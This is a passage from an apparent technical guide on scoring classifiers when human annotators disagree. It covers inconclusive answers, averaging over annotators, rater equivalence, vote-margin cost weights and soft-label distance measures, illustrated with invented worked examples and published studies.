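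*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases, with few errors. For the 900 pairs from different guns, they made five false identifications, 572 correct eliminations and 323 inconclusive decisions. They were right 99% of the time on these pairs if the inconclusive decisions are excluded, and 64% if they are counted in the total.

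Examiners also chose "inconclusive" for 36% of the pairs from different guns but only 6% of the pairs from the same gun. As with the bladder scans, the undecided answer was evidence for one side, here the suspect's. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to tell the defence about inconclusive results.

Some researchers have proposed judging each inconclusive answer by whether the evidence justified it, for example by asking a panel of experts. If the panel found too few marks to decide, "inconclusive" would be correct and a definite answer would be an error. Guyll and colleagues describe the main objection, that an examiner who correctly identified the gun could be marked wrong. The panel could also be mistaken.

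Three-way accuracy works like this panel, because it counts the classifier's definite answers on ten contested items as errors. The objection is strong when the items have a correct answer that is hidden, as bullets do, and weaker when they are questions of judgment.

Counting every inconclusive answer as correct is also a problem, because some of them are failures. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a quality control programme that used disguised test cases, compares an inconclusive result to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which a substance may be present but can't be measured. It adds that a laboratory should investigate an inconclusive result when it expected a definite one, because the analysis could contain an error.

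The choice also depends on the examiner. Guyll and colleagues found that some examiners often answered "inconclusive" for pairs from different guns while others rarely or never did, which suggests that their thresholds differ. An examiner's threshold may also change between a test and a real case. *The Neglected Error* cites evidence that inconclusive answers are far more common in studies than in casework. If examiners give definite answers in court cases where they would have answered "inconclusive" in a study, the study's error rate doesn't apply to those answers. Likewise, a platform that tests a classifier at 85% coverage and then sets it to decide every item needs a new test, because the 97.3% doesn't cover the items it used to leave undecided.

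## Scoring single answers against divided votes

Many classifiers must give every item one label, with no "cannot tell" option. A team can still use every vote to test such a classifier by scoring it against each annotator's labels separately and then averaging the scores.

### One annotator at a time

In the original invented set, three annotators cast 300 votes on 100 chatbot answers. On 76 of the 80 unanimous answers, the classifier's label matches all three votes, and on the other four it matches none. On the 20 contested answers, it sides with the majority 12 times (two matching votes) and with the lone dissenter eight times (one matching vote). Its average score is

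*(76 × 3 + 12 × 2 + 8 × 1) / 300 = 260 / 300 = 86.7%*

No classifier could score 100% on this test, because one answer can't match both sides of a split vote. Always giving the majority label earns the highest possible score, matching 80 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 280 of 300 votes, or 93.3%. This is the majority label's average vote share, and the coin-toss model predicts the same score for a new annotator scored against the majority. The classifier is 6.7 points below this maximum.

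The ceiling partly reflects how the team asked the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a paper on checking language models that replace human raters, points out that a person may find several ratings reasonable but have to choose one. If all 20 dissenters in the invented set would also have accepted the majority label, a classifier that always gave that label would have satisfied every annotator.

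Averaging over annotators can change which classifier scores higher. Call the usual classifier P, and call the rival from the discussion of exclusion Q. Q is worse on clear answers and better at matching the majority on contested ones:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous answers matched | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Contested answers where it sides with the majority | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 88% | 90% |
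| Average score over the annotators | 86.7% | 84.7% |

Q gains six contested answers that each add only one matching vote, while P gains four unanimous answers that each add three. Which ranking a team should trust depends on what the votes represent.

### Two questions about the task

Resnick and colleagues suggest that a team ask two questions before choosing a reference. The first is whether each item has a correct answer, which they call objectivity and illustrate by contrasting tumours with jokes. The second is whether every mistake does the same harm, however obvious the item is, which they call equanimity.

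Whether missing an easy case does more harm than missing a hard one can depend on who is harmed. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see. But a hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have caught.

Each combination of answers leads to a recommendation:

| Is there a correct answer? | Are all mistakes equally bad? | What to do |
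|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Score against each annotator and average |
| Yes | No, obvious ones are worse | Score against each annotator and average, as a practical choice |
| Yes | Yes, and the team can find out the truth | Score against the truth |
| Yes | Yes, but the team can't find out the truth | No method has a theoretical justification |

When there is no correct answer, Resnick and colleagues value a classifier's answer by the share of people who agree with it. If 70% of people agree, the answer is worth 0.7. A randomly chosen annotator will agree with it 70% of the time, so scoring against one such annotator's labels gives the right result on average, however unusual that person's views are. Averaging over several annotators keeps the score right on average and makes it depend less on which annotators were chosen.

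When an item has a correct answer but obvious mistakes are worse than less obvious ones, formulas other than averaging could also penalise the obvious mistakes more heavily. Resnick and colleagues prefer averaging because a team can calculate it directly from the votes.

If the truth matters equally on every item, they want teams to make every effort to obtain it, at least for a sample. For instance, an investigation can confirm a fraud. They think teams will rarely face the case in the last row, because a truth that nobody can observe is usually a matter of judgment, and obvious mistakes usually do more harm than less obvious ones.

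Medicine may be more of an exception than they allow. The reference labels for the CheXpert X-rays described earlier come from a panel's votes, but whether a heart is enlarged is a physical fact. A missed finding matters about as much to a patient whether or not it was obvious.

### When a majority vote gets the order wrong

Majority voting exaggerates the majority opinion. Resnick and colleagues show this with an invented task that has no correct answers. On 35% of the items, 90% of people would say yes, and on the other 65%, only 30% would. One classifier labels every item yes, and another labels every item no. The average person agrees with the first on 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 51% of items and with the second on 49%, so the first is slightly better.

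A panel of three reverses this order. The majority says yes on 97.2% of the first kind of item and on 21.6% of the second, so "always yes" scores 48.1% and "always no" scores 51.9%. Larger panels widen the gap, towards 35% and 65%, because the majority of a large enough panel says no to almost every item of the second kind, even though 30% of annotators would say yes.

For tasks with a correct answer, Resnick and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right 99% of the time and annotators who are right on 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones. The classifier scores 74% against one annotator and 88% against a majority of five. With much better annotators, whose kappa of 0.82 counts as "almost perfect" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, it still scores only 94% against one of them, so its 1% error rate looks like 6%.

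Resnick and colleagues also built a case in which a three-person panel reverses the true order of two classifiers, R and S, while a single annotator preserves it. The task has three kinds of item:

| Kind of item | Share of items | Annotators who are right | R is right | S is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Clear no | 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Barely visible yes | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

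R is the better classifier by ten points, but the labels hide nearly all of its lead:

| Reference | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 74% | 64% |
| One annotator | 61.52% | 61.44% |
| Majority of three | 63.14% | 63.31% |

R's biggest advantage is on the barely visible items, where the annotators' labels are only slightly better than chance, so R gets little credit for being right. S's advantage is on the clear "no" items, which a panel of three labels correctly 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single annotator. The panel's labels for the barely visible items improve only from 54% to 56% correct, so using the panel helps S more than R. By the same calculation, a panel of five would also rank S first, and a panel of seven would rank R first again.

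This example proves that larger panels aren't always safer, but it doesn't show that they often mislead. R and S are less than 0.2 points apart in both human-scored comparisons, a difference too small for any ordinary test set to detect. In another of Resnick and colleagues' examples, which uses a score for predicted probabilities, the reversal happens only if a classifier's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9% and 96.1%. Losing a ten-point lead is the more practical worry, and scoring against a single annotator doesn't prevent it.

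### How many annotators a classifier is worth

An average score of 86.7% is hard to judge without knowing how well people would do on the same test. Resnick and colleagues address this with rater equivalence, the number of annotators whose combined judgment scores as well as the classifier's. To calculate it, a team sets aside one annotator's labels as the reference. For panels of one, two or more of the other annotators, the team combines the labels into a single answer per item and scores those answers against the reference. It repeats this with different annotators set aside, averages the scores for each panel size, and finds the size that matches the classifier's score.

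In the invented set, a panel of zero people is scored by always choosing the more common label, "harmless", which matches 70% of the votes. One annotator matches another 86.7% of the time, as the kappa calculation showed. Classifier P also scores 86.7%, so it is equivalent to one annotator. Q scores 84.7%, which makes it equivalent to (84.7 − 70) / (86.7 − 70) = 0.88 annotators. Having a person label 88% of the answers and marking the rest harmless would give the same expected score.

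Resnick and colleagues warn that a team must score the classifier and the people against the same reference. The team therefore can't compare P's 88% agreement with the majority label to the 86.7% agreement between two annotators. When P and a person are both scored against single annotators, P does not score higher.

The method gave very different results for three existing classifiers:

- One detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, each of which 10 to 20 people had labelled. It was worth 7.6 annotators after an adjustment to make its probabilities match people's votes, and 4.2 before. Its developers had found it better than groups of three people but worse than groups of five. They used a different sample of comments and a ten-person majority as the reference.
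- Another predicts how many people will consider a news event certainly accurate. It was worth 0.48 annotators, so asking one person about every second event would be about as informative.
- The third is Reddit's own voting system, used to predict which of two images people prefer. It was worth 2.4 annotators, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

A poor method of combining people's votes makes a classifier look better than it is. For the Reddit images, Resnick and colleagues also tried treating the panel's vote shares as its probabilities. A single person's vote then becomes a 100% prediction for that person's choice, which is penalized heavily when it is wrong. By that comparison, Reddit's votes would match a panel of 11.4 people. The researchers' preferred method uses the rest of the data to estimate how often the next person agrees after a given set of votes.

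*Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues) similarly compares a model's disagreement with annotators to the annotators' disagreement with each other. In the invented set, both are 13.3%. On two medical imaging tasks, this measure ranked the paper's models above the best human expert in the data, which conventional scores had not shown.

### A score of 60%

Human comparisons matter most when the experts disagree a lot. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and the reference label for each pair comes from one researcher who was strongly confident in the judgment and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

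The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These numbers alone can't distinguish poor judgment by the model from labels so personal that nobody could predict them.

Baig and colleagues therefore estimated how well another researcher would do. They scored each proposal using one of two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who provided the label, then checked which proposal in each pair scored higher. The result matched the label in 77% of the 85 pairs where they could make the comparison. That is 27 percentage points better than guessing, while Fable 5 was about 10 points better. On Resnick and colleagues' scale, with guessing as zero, Fable 5 is worth roughly 0.4 of a researcher.

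The 77% is a rough figure. The two scores often came from different people, who may use the 1-to-5 scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each. Without them, 52 pairs remain. On those, the human estimate falls to 70% and Fable 5 gets 62%, which shrinks the gap from 17 points to eight. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

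The human estimate of 77% also applies only to the clearest cases. Before the discussions and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. A model that matched the 77% would agree with researchers about proposals they find easy to tell apart, but it might not share their judgment in general.

### Weighting mistakes by the vote margin

Another way to keep every vote is to keep the majority label as the reference but charge less for mistakes on contested items. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each item a cost that depends on how lopsided its vote was:

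*cost of an item = |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|*

Adding 1 to both counts keeps the cost finite when the vote is unanimous. A 10-0 vote has a cost of 2.40 and a 6-4 vote has a cost of 0.34, so a mistake on the first is about seven times as expensive. The score, which they call normalized excess cost, is

*normalized excess cost = total cost of the items the classifier got wrong / total cost of all items*

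If every item cost the same, this would be the ordinary error rate. In the invented set, a 3-0 vote costs log(4/1) = 1.39 and a 2-1 vote costs log(3/2) = 0.41. Classifier P makes four mistakes on unanimous answers and eight on contested ones:

*(4 × 1.39 + 8 × 0.41) / (80 × 1.39 + 20 × 0.41) = 7.4%*

Its error rate is 12%, so most of its mistakes are on answers that this method treats as cheap.

Kang and Mussmann found a larger gap on Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers had labelled toxic or not. A simple word-frequency model had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of 1.8%. The gap was smaller for photos of turkeys that people had checked for injuries (6.7% and 4.2%). It was smaller still for plant photos labelled wild or cultivated (11.7% and 10.4%), where the costs came from one language model's confidence ratings instead of votes.

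The 1.8% is easy to misread because a model can get a low normalized excess cost while ignoring what the comments say. One training method tried on Jigsaw produced a model that gave nearly every comment the same label, and its cost was 97%, so a model that always gave the opposite label would have a cost of only about 3%. Toxic comments are a minority in this data set and tend to have closer votes, so missing them adds little to the total. The result also depends on the formula, since a version that discounts contested comments more steeply cut the 1.8% to 0.9%.

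Averaging over annotators also weights each mistake by the vote margin. On a 2-1 answer, a classifier scores 2/3 for matching the majority and 1/3 for matching the dissenter, so a mistake loses 1/3 of a point. On a 3-0 answer, a mistake loses a full point. In general, the loss is the majority's vote share minus the minority's. P loses (4 × 1 + 8 × 1/3) / 100 = 6.7%, the difference between 93.3% and 86.7%.

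Exclusion and ordinary accuracy fit the same scheme. If a team drops the contested answers, a mistake on them costs nothing. If it scores every answer against the majority label, a mistake on a contested answer costs as much as any other. This table shows the cost of each classifier's mistakes as a share of the highest possible cost:

| Method | Cost of a mistake on a 2-1 answer, compared with a 3-0 answer | P | Q |
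|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Normalized excess cost | 0.29 | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| Average over annotators | 0.33 | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 1 | 12.0% | 10.0% |

Q's score is the same at any weight because Q gets a tenth of both clear and contested items wrong. P is better whenever a mistake on a contested item counts for less than two-thirds as much as a mistake on a clear one. The team therefore only needs to decide whether the weight is above or below two-thirds to choose between P and Q.

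Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. Across Kang and Mussmann's experiments, normalized excess cost and the error rate usually ranked models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98.

The two weighted methods differ when items have different numbers of labels. A 2-1 vote and a 20-10 vote split in the same proportion, so averaging over annotators gives a mistake on either a penalty of 1/3. Kang and Mussmann's formula gives a penalty of 0.41 for the 2-1 vote and 0.65 for the 20-10 vote, because the same split among thirty people is better evidence of a real majority than among three.

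### Is a contested mistake really cheaper?

Kang and Mussmann concede their costs assume that items with more annotator agreement matter more. They argue that the costs only need to rank items correctly, with clearer items above less clear ones. This is plausible for a joke that about half of people find offensive, because either decision will draw about as many objections. It is also plausible for high blood pressure, another of their examples, where the cost is the distance from a diagnostic threshold of 130. Calling a patient with a reading of 131 healthy probably does less harm than making the same mistake at 180.

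When radiologists disagree about a tumour, however, the split vote measures how hard the tumour is to see, not how dangerous it is. A classifier might be most useful on these scans, because a radiologist would probably catch the obvious tumours without help. If a team weights scans by vote margin, the classifier gets little credit for the cases where doctors need a second opinion.

When annotators vote on a hidden fact, the penalty for contradicting the majority should still be less than 1, because the majority may be wrong. Suppose that tumours are present in half of the scans and that each radiologist is independently right 90% of the time. A 2-1 majority is then also right 90% of the time. A classifier that contradicts it is right only 10% of the time, so the penalty should be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is far more than the 0.33 from averaging and is above the two-thirds at which Q overtakes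 P.

If each radiologist is right only 80% of the time, the cost is 0.6 and P is ahead again. So the choice between the classifiers depends on how accurate the radiologists are, and the team can't learn that from the votes without assumptions like these. The team needs some confirmed diagnoses, as Resnick and colleagues recommend.

### Whose agreement counts?

Weighting by the margin also favours the views of the largest group. Suppose annotators A and B belong to a majority group, and C, who belongs to a minority, cast all 20 dissenting votes. The scores against each person would be:

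| Classifier | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 88% | 84% | 86.7% |
| Always sides with A and B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Always sides with C | 80% | 80% | 100% | 86.7% |

A classifier gets the highest attainable score by agreeing with A and B rather than C on every contested answer. Agreeing with C on a contested answer earns a third of a point under averaging and nothing under majority voting. Under either method, a developer who tunes a classifier to raise its score will move it towards A and B.

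Kang and Mussmann recognise that calling contested items "low-cost" could excuse poor performance on items that are contested because they affect people who are underrepresented among the annotators. They recommend using a diverse group of annotators and checking whether low agreement is concentrated on items about particular groups.

Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for each group of interest, with labels from its own members. This requires enough annotators from each group, because a team can't tell a group's view from an individual's when the group has only one annotator, like C. But even the simple table above helps. P and the classifier that always sides with C have the same average score, 86.7%, and only the separate columns show that P agrees with the three annotators at almost equal rates.

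## Scoring predicted probabilities against soft labels

Most classifiers compute a probability for each category before choosing one. A team can score these probabilities by comparing them with soft labels, such as 2/3 harmful and 1/3 harmless for an answer that two of three annotators called harmful.

### Two models and one contested answer

Suppose a confident model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.9 for that answer, and a cautious model gives it 0.6. Both count as correct because they rank the majority label first, but one probability is much closer to the votes than the other.

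The simplest measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences over the categories:

*confident model: |2/3 − 0.9| + |1/3 − 0.1| = 0.47*

*cautious model: |2/3 − 0.6| + |1/3 − 0.4| = 0.13*

A perfect prediction has a distance of 0, and the worst possible one has a distance of 2. Some papers report half of this, the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

Cross-entropy uses logarithms instead of differences:

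*cross-entropy = −(sum over the categories of vote share × log of the model's probability)*

A prediction that exactly matches the annotators' vote shares still has a cross-entropy above 0 if they disagreed. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the vote, which measures how divided it is. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy of a two-way vote runs from 0 when it is unanimous to 1 when it is evenly split. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this minimum from the cross-entropy, so an exact match scores 0.

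Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the vote shares and the model's probabilities into a midpoint, then averages the KL divergence of each from that midpoint. The square root of the divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance, and both range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Confident model | Cautious model | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
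| KL divergence | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

The cautious model scores better on every measure. If the team had used the majority label as the reference instead, the confident model would have had the lower cross-entropy, 0.15 versus 0.74.

Papers abbreviate both the Jensen-Shannon distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence as "JSD", although the two values for the confident model differ by a factor of four. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) report the distance in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, while *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the divergence.

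None of these measures accounts for the order of the categories. Suppose all three annotators label a chatbot's response to a dangerous request "complies". One model gives 2/3 to "complies" and 1/3 to "partly complies", and another gives 2/3 to "complies" and 1/3 to "refuses". Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.67. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each piece of misplaced probability by the number of categories it has to move, so it is 0.33 for the first model and 0.67 for the second.

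The correlation of entropies needs many items. For each item, the team calculates the entropy of the annotators' votes and the entropy of the model's probabilities, then correlates the two lists. A high correlation means the model tends to be less certain about the items that divide annotators more.

### How the measures can mislead

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) points out that cross-entropy is hard to compare between data sets because its minimum depends on how much the annotators disagreed. In the invented set of 100 answers, 20 of which are contested, a model that reproduced every vote share would have an average cross-entropy of 0.18. If 40 answers had 2-1 votes, a model that did the same would average 0.37.

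KL divergence removes that problem but still penalizes overconfidence severely. If the confident model raised its probability for "harmful" from 0.9 to 0.99, its Manhattan distance would grow from 0.47 to 0.65, while its KL divergence would grow from 0.29 to 1.31. At a probability of 1, KL divergence is infinite, so one annotator's careless vote can dominate the average for a whole test set. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, regard this severity as an advantage because it stops a model from ruling out a label that some annotators chose.

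KL divergence also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size differently. On the 2-1 answer, where the soft label for "harmful" is 0.67, a model that predicts 0.87 and one that predicts 0.47 both have a Manhattan distance of 0.4. Their KL divergences are 0.19 and 0.12, so the second model scores better even though it gives the minority label the higher probability.

The Manhattan distance has a different weakness. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) warns that a model can do well on contested items by predicting about 0.5 everywhere, because the vote shares on those items are close to 0.5 too. This table shows the average Manhattan distance of classifier P on the invented set, for different ways of setting its confidence:

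| Probability P gives to the label it chooses | Unanimous answers | Contested answers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 on unanimous answers, 0.6 on contested ones | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 for both labels on every answer | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

On the contested answers alone, a model that always predicts 0.5 would beat P at its most confident by a wide margin, but the constant model would score poorly on the unanimous answers.

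The correlation of entropies also detects a model with the same uncertainty on every answer, because its correlation is undefined. But this measure ignores which label the model prefers. The version of P that varies its confidence has a correlation of 1, although it disagrees with the majority on 12 answers. *Interpretive Variation* therefore reports several measures in three groups: where people disagree, how far the model is from the vote shares, and whether its probabilities match the votes in general.

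### The argument for soft labels, and what can go wrong with it

The argument for scoring models this way is that vote shares estimate how people judge an item, that a good model should reproduce those judgments, and that scoring by distance from the vote shares rewards a model for doing so.

Vote shares reliably estimate how people judge only when there are many votes. Suppose 90% of all possible annotators would call an answer harmful, and a model gives exactly 0.9. With three annotators per answer, 73% of panels will be unanimous for "harmful", and the model's Manhattan distance from the vote shares will average 0.29. A model that gives 1.0 will average 0.20. The overconfident model gets the better score because most panels of three include no dissenter. With five votes, it still scores better, at 0.20 against 0.24. With 100 votes, the accurate model scores better, at about 0.05 against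 0.20.

Cross-entropy, KL divergence and the Brier score, which squares the differences before adding them up, don't have this flaw. With each of them, the model that gives the true share gets the best score on average, however small the panels are. A team with three or five votes per item therefore has a reason to prefer one of these, even though they have their own drawbacks.

Collecting more votes also doesn't correct for a panel that differs from the people the team cares about. Suppose 30% of a platform's users belong to a group in which 80% would call an answer harmful, and only 20% of the other users would. Across all users, the share is 38%. If every annotator comes from the larger group, the vote share will approach 20% as votes are added, and a model that correctly predicts 38% will have a Manhattan distance of about 0.36 from the soft label.

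Scoring against soft labels assumes that a good model should reproduce how people judge. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators disagree for good reasons, the vote distribution is the correct target and not just a noisy estimate of one. This fits questions of judgment, such as whether a request is polite, but it can be badly wrong when the question is about a fact that annotators can't observe directly. If 40% of radiologists see a tumour on a scan and a biopsy confirms it, a model that gives the tumour a probability of 0.99 has a Manhattan distance of 1.18 from the soft label, while a model that gives it 0.4 has a perfect score of 0.

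Even without a biopsy, the vote share is usually not the probability that the majority is right. In the earlier example, where each radiologist is independently right 90% of the time, a 2-1 majority for a tumour was also right 90% of the time. The confident model's 0.9 would be correct and the cautious model's 0.6 too low, yet every measure in the first table ranks the cautious model higher.

The two kinds of target can differ for handwritten digits. The writer knows which digit they meant, but a 7 may look like a 1 to most readers. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to judge digit images, with about six judging each image. For each of the ten digits, the annotators said whether the image showed it, with "unsure" as an option. Their most common answer differed from the original label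 for about 3% of the real handwritten images and about 33% of the images that a model had generated to be ambiguous.

The researchers then trained small neural networks on these labels. On contested handwritten digits, the most capable network had a KL divergence of 1.66 when trained on majority labels and 0.67 when trained on soft labels. The network trained on soft labels matched the original labels on 73.7% of these digits, compared with 72.5% for one trained on the original labels. That gap is within the variation between training runs, so training on soft labels did no visible harm to accuracy here.

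*The distance rewards a model for reproducing the votes.* The measures do this to different degrees. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposed soft accuracy, adapted from satellite image analysis, where one patch of land can be partly forest and partly water. Soft accuracy adds up, across categories, the smaller of the vote share and the model's probability. The confident model gets 2/3 + 0.1 = 77% and the cautious model gets 0.6 + 1/3 = 93%. For single-label tasks, soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance.

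Soft accuracy is provably never higher than 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a common way to turn the divergence into a score. If annotators split evenly between two labels and a model gives those labels probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, its soft accuracy is 0.7 but its Jensen-Shannon score is 0.93. A reader could easily take 0.93 as a sign of a nearly perfect prediction.

To find out which measures match people's opinions of the predictions, Kurniawan and colleagues asked practising lawyers. The data came from an Australian charity that gives free legal help. Lawyers had assigned each request to one or more of 33 areas of law, and models had learned to predict the share of lawyers who would choose each area. A new round of lawyers saw a request with both the real shares and the predicted ones, without a requirement to pick only one, and said which was more accurate. The researchers then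 correlated each model's score with how often the lawyers chose its prediction:

| Measure | Correlation with the lawyers' choices |
|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.69 |
| Soft F1 (a version of soft accuracy for items with several labels) | 0.61 |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of entropies | −0.20 |

Only the top two correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers call both modest. When they compared rankings instead of scores, no measure matched the lawyers' choices significantly. The lawyers agreed very little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17), which limits how well any measure could match them. The study covers one data set in which an item can have several labels, so its results may not apply to yes/no tasks.

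### How close models get to the votes

In an early large test in 2020, Nie and colleagues compared nine language models with the labels in ChaosNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, and with those for a set of short stories labeled as many times. The models were right on about 90% of the items that people agreed on most and about 50% of the items that people agreed on least, barely better than guessing.

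The models' probabilities were also far from the annotators' votes. On one group of sentence pairs, all nine models had a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.31 to 0.32 from the votes, while giving all labels equal probability was closer, at 0.30. The votes of a new group of 100 annotators were within 0.07 of the original group's. The model with the lowest accuracy also had the lowest KL divergence, and equal probabilities beat all nine models on that measure. All these pairs had originally split 3-2, so spreading probability across the labels was a good strategy.

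Models have improved a lot since then, but high accuracy still doesn't guarantee that a model's uncertainty matches people's. In 2026, Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models on statements about photos. The strongest models matched the majority label on more than 90% of statements when they read the caption, but the models' uncertainty only weakly tracked the annotators'.

The main recent comparison is the 2025 edition of the LeWiDi competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues describe. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four data sets. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, but an analysis by Rizzi and colleagues had found that it behaves in counterintuitive ways and that the Manhattan distance suits two-category tasks better. The organisers therefore switched to the Manhattan distance for unordered labels and the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The table compares the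 best system on each data set with a baseline that always predicts the most common vote distribution from the training data, and with random predictions:

| Task | Measure | Best system | Most common distribution | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | Manhattan | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |
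| Whether one sentence follows from another (the VariErr data) | Manhattan, adapted for several labels | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

To match the ratings, the best system's probability had to move by an average of three-quarters of a point on the sarcasm scale. For irony, the best system's estimate of the vote share was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. The organisers note that the sarcasm and paraphrase scores aren't comparable because the Wasserstein distance has a different maximum for each scale.

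Some of the remaining distance comes from the small number of votes, about five per item in the irony data. On an item that 80% of people would call ironic, a model that predicted exactly 0.8 would still average a Manhattan distance of 0.26. On an evenly divided item, a perfect model would average 0.38. A score of 0.42 therefore overstates the model's error, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what share of people would call each item ironic.

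Such a score is easier to interpret alongside the distance between human annotators' own label distributions. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares models' label distributions with those of human annotators, and compares the annotators with one another by splitting them into groups in ten ways. The total variation distance was 0.45 between groups of people, 0.57 between GPT-5 and people, and 0.75 for a randomised baseline. GPT-5 therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the random and human results. A combination of several models reached 0.49, which is nearly the same as the distance between groups of people but might look poor without that comparison.

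### When matching the distribution lowers accuracy

Developers who want a model to match vote shares can also train it on them. Singh and colleagues trained the same small classifier on soft labels and on majority labels, ten times each, for three tasks. With soft labels, KL divergence was 13% lower on ChaosNLI, 16% lower on politeness judgments and 32% lower on hard-to-recognise photos. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its table supports that figure only for the photos.) Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the other two tasks. The correlation of entropies on ChaosNLI rose from 0.13 to only 0.28.

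Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, found a less comfortable result. They trained image classifiers to recognise 14 types of script in 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts. The soft labels came from an expert's graded scores for each manuscript's style, not from votes. The researchers paid special attention to 97 "transitional" pages, on which no script type received as much as 60% of the expert's weight. All the scores come from manuscripts that the models had not seen in training:

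| Training on | Top-label accuracy on transitional pages | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 44% | 0.386 |
| Soft labels (three variants) | 24% to 28% | 0.271 to 0.275 |
| Hard labels, blurred equally towards all types | 43% | 0.351 |

With soft labels, the models' predicted distributions came much closer to the expert's assessment, but the models named the reference type far less often. The improvement in the distributions is statistically significant in the main runs. The fall in accuracy is not significant (p = 0.19), because the 97 pages come from only 16 manuscripts and accuracy changed on just five of these manuscripts. The data are consistent with both a large loss of accuracy and no loss. Across all 715 pages, accuracy was 54% with hard labels and 51% to 52% with soft labels, and this difference is not significant either.

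The way the researchers built the soft labels may explain much of the loss. On 115 of the 690 pages with usable soft labels, the type with the most weight in the soft label differed from the hard label. For example, the expert might score a page as a mixture of square and cursive, which the researchers converted mostly into "semi-square", while the hard label was "square". A model that reproduced the soft labels perfectly would get all 115 pages wrong when scored against the hard labels. This can't happen in Singh and colleagues' study, where the hard label is always the class with the most weight in the soft label.

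Naryzhnyi and colleagues also point out that a distance-based comparison isn't neutral, because the soft-label models trained on a target of the same form. Kohli raises the same concern about KL divergence, which for a given set of votes differs from the soft-label training loss only by a constant. Kohli therefore also used the correlation of entropies and the Brier score, which none of the models had trained on. Another useful check is to blur the hard labels equally. This made the manuscript models less overconfident but hardly brought them closer to the expert, so the expert's scores contained information that equal blurring couldn't replace.

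### Predicting each annotator's label

A soft label records how many annotators dissented but not which ones. In the invented set, the soft labels are the same whether annotator C cast all 20 dissenting votes or the three annotators split them. A model that gives 2/3 to the majority label on every contested answer has a distance of zero in both cases.

A model that predicts each annotator's label separately can distinguish the two cases. If it learns that C reads the guideline more strictly, it can match all 300 votes instead of the 280 possible with a single answer per item. A team can average these predictions into a soft label but can't recover the individual labels from the soft label.

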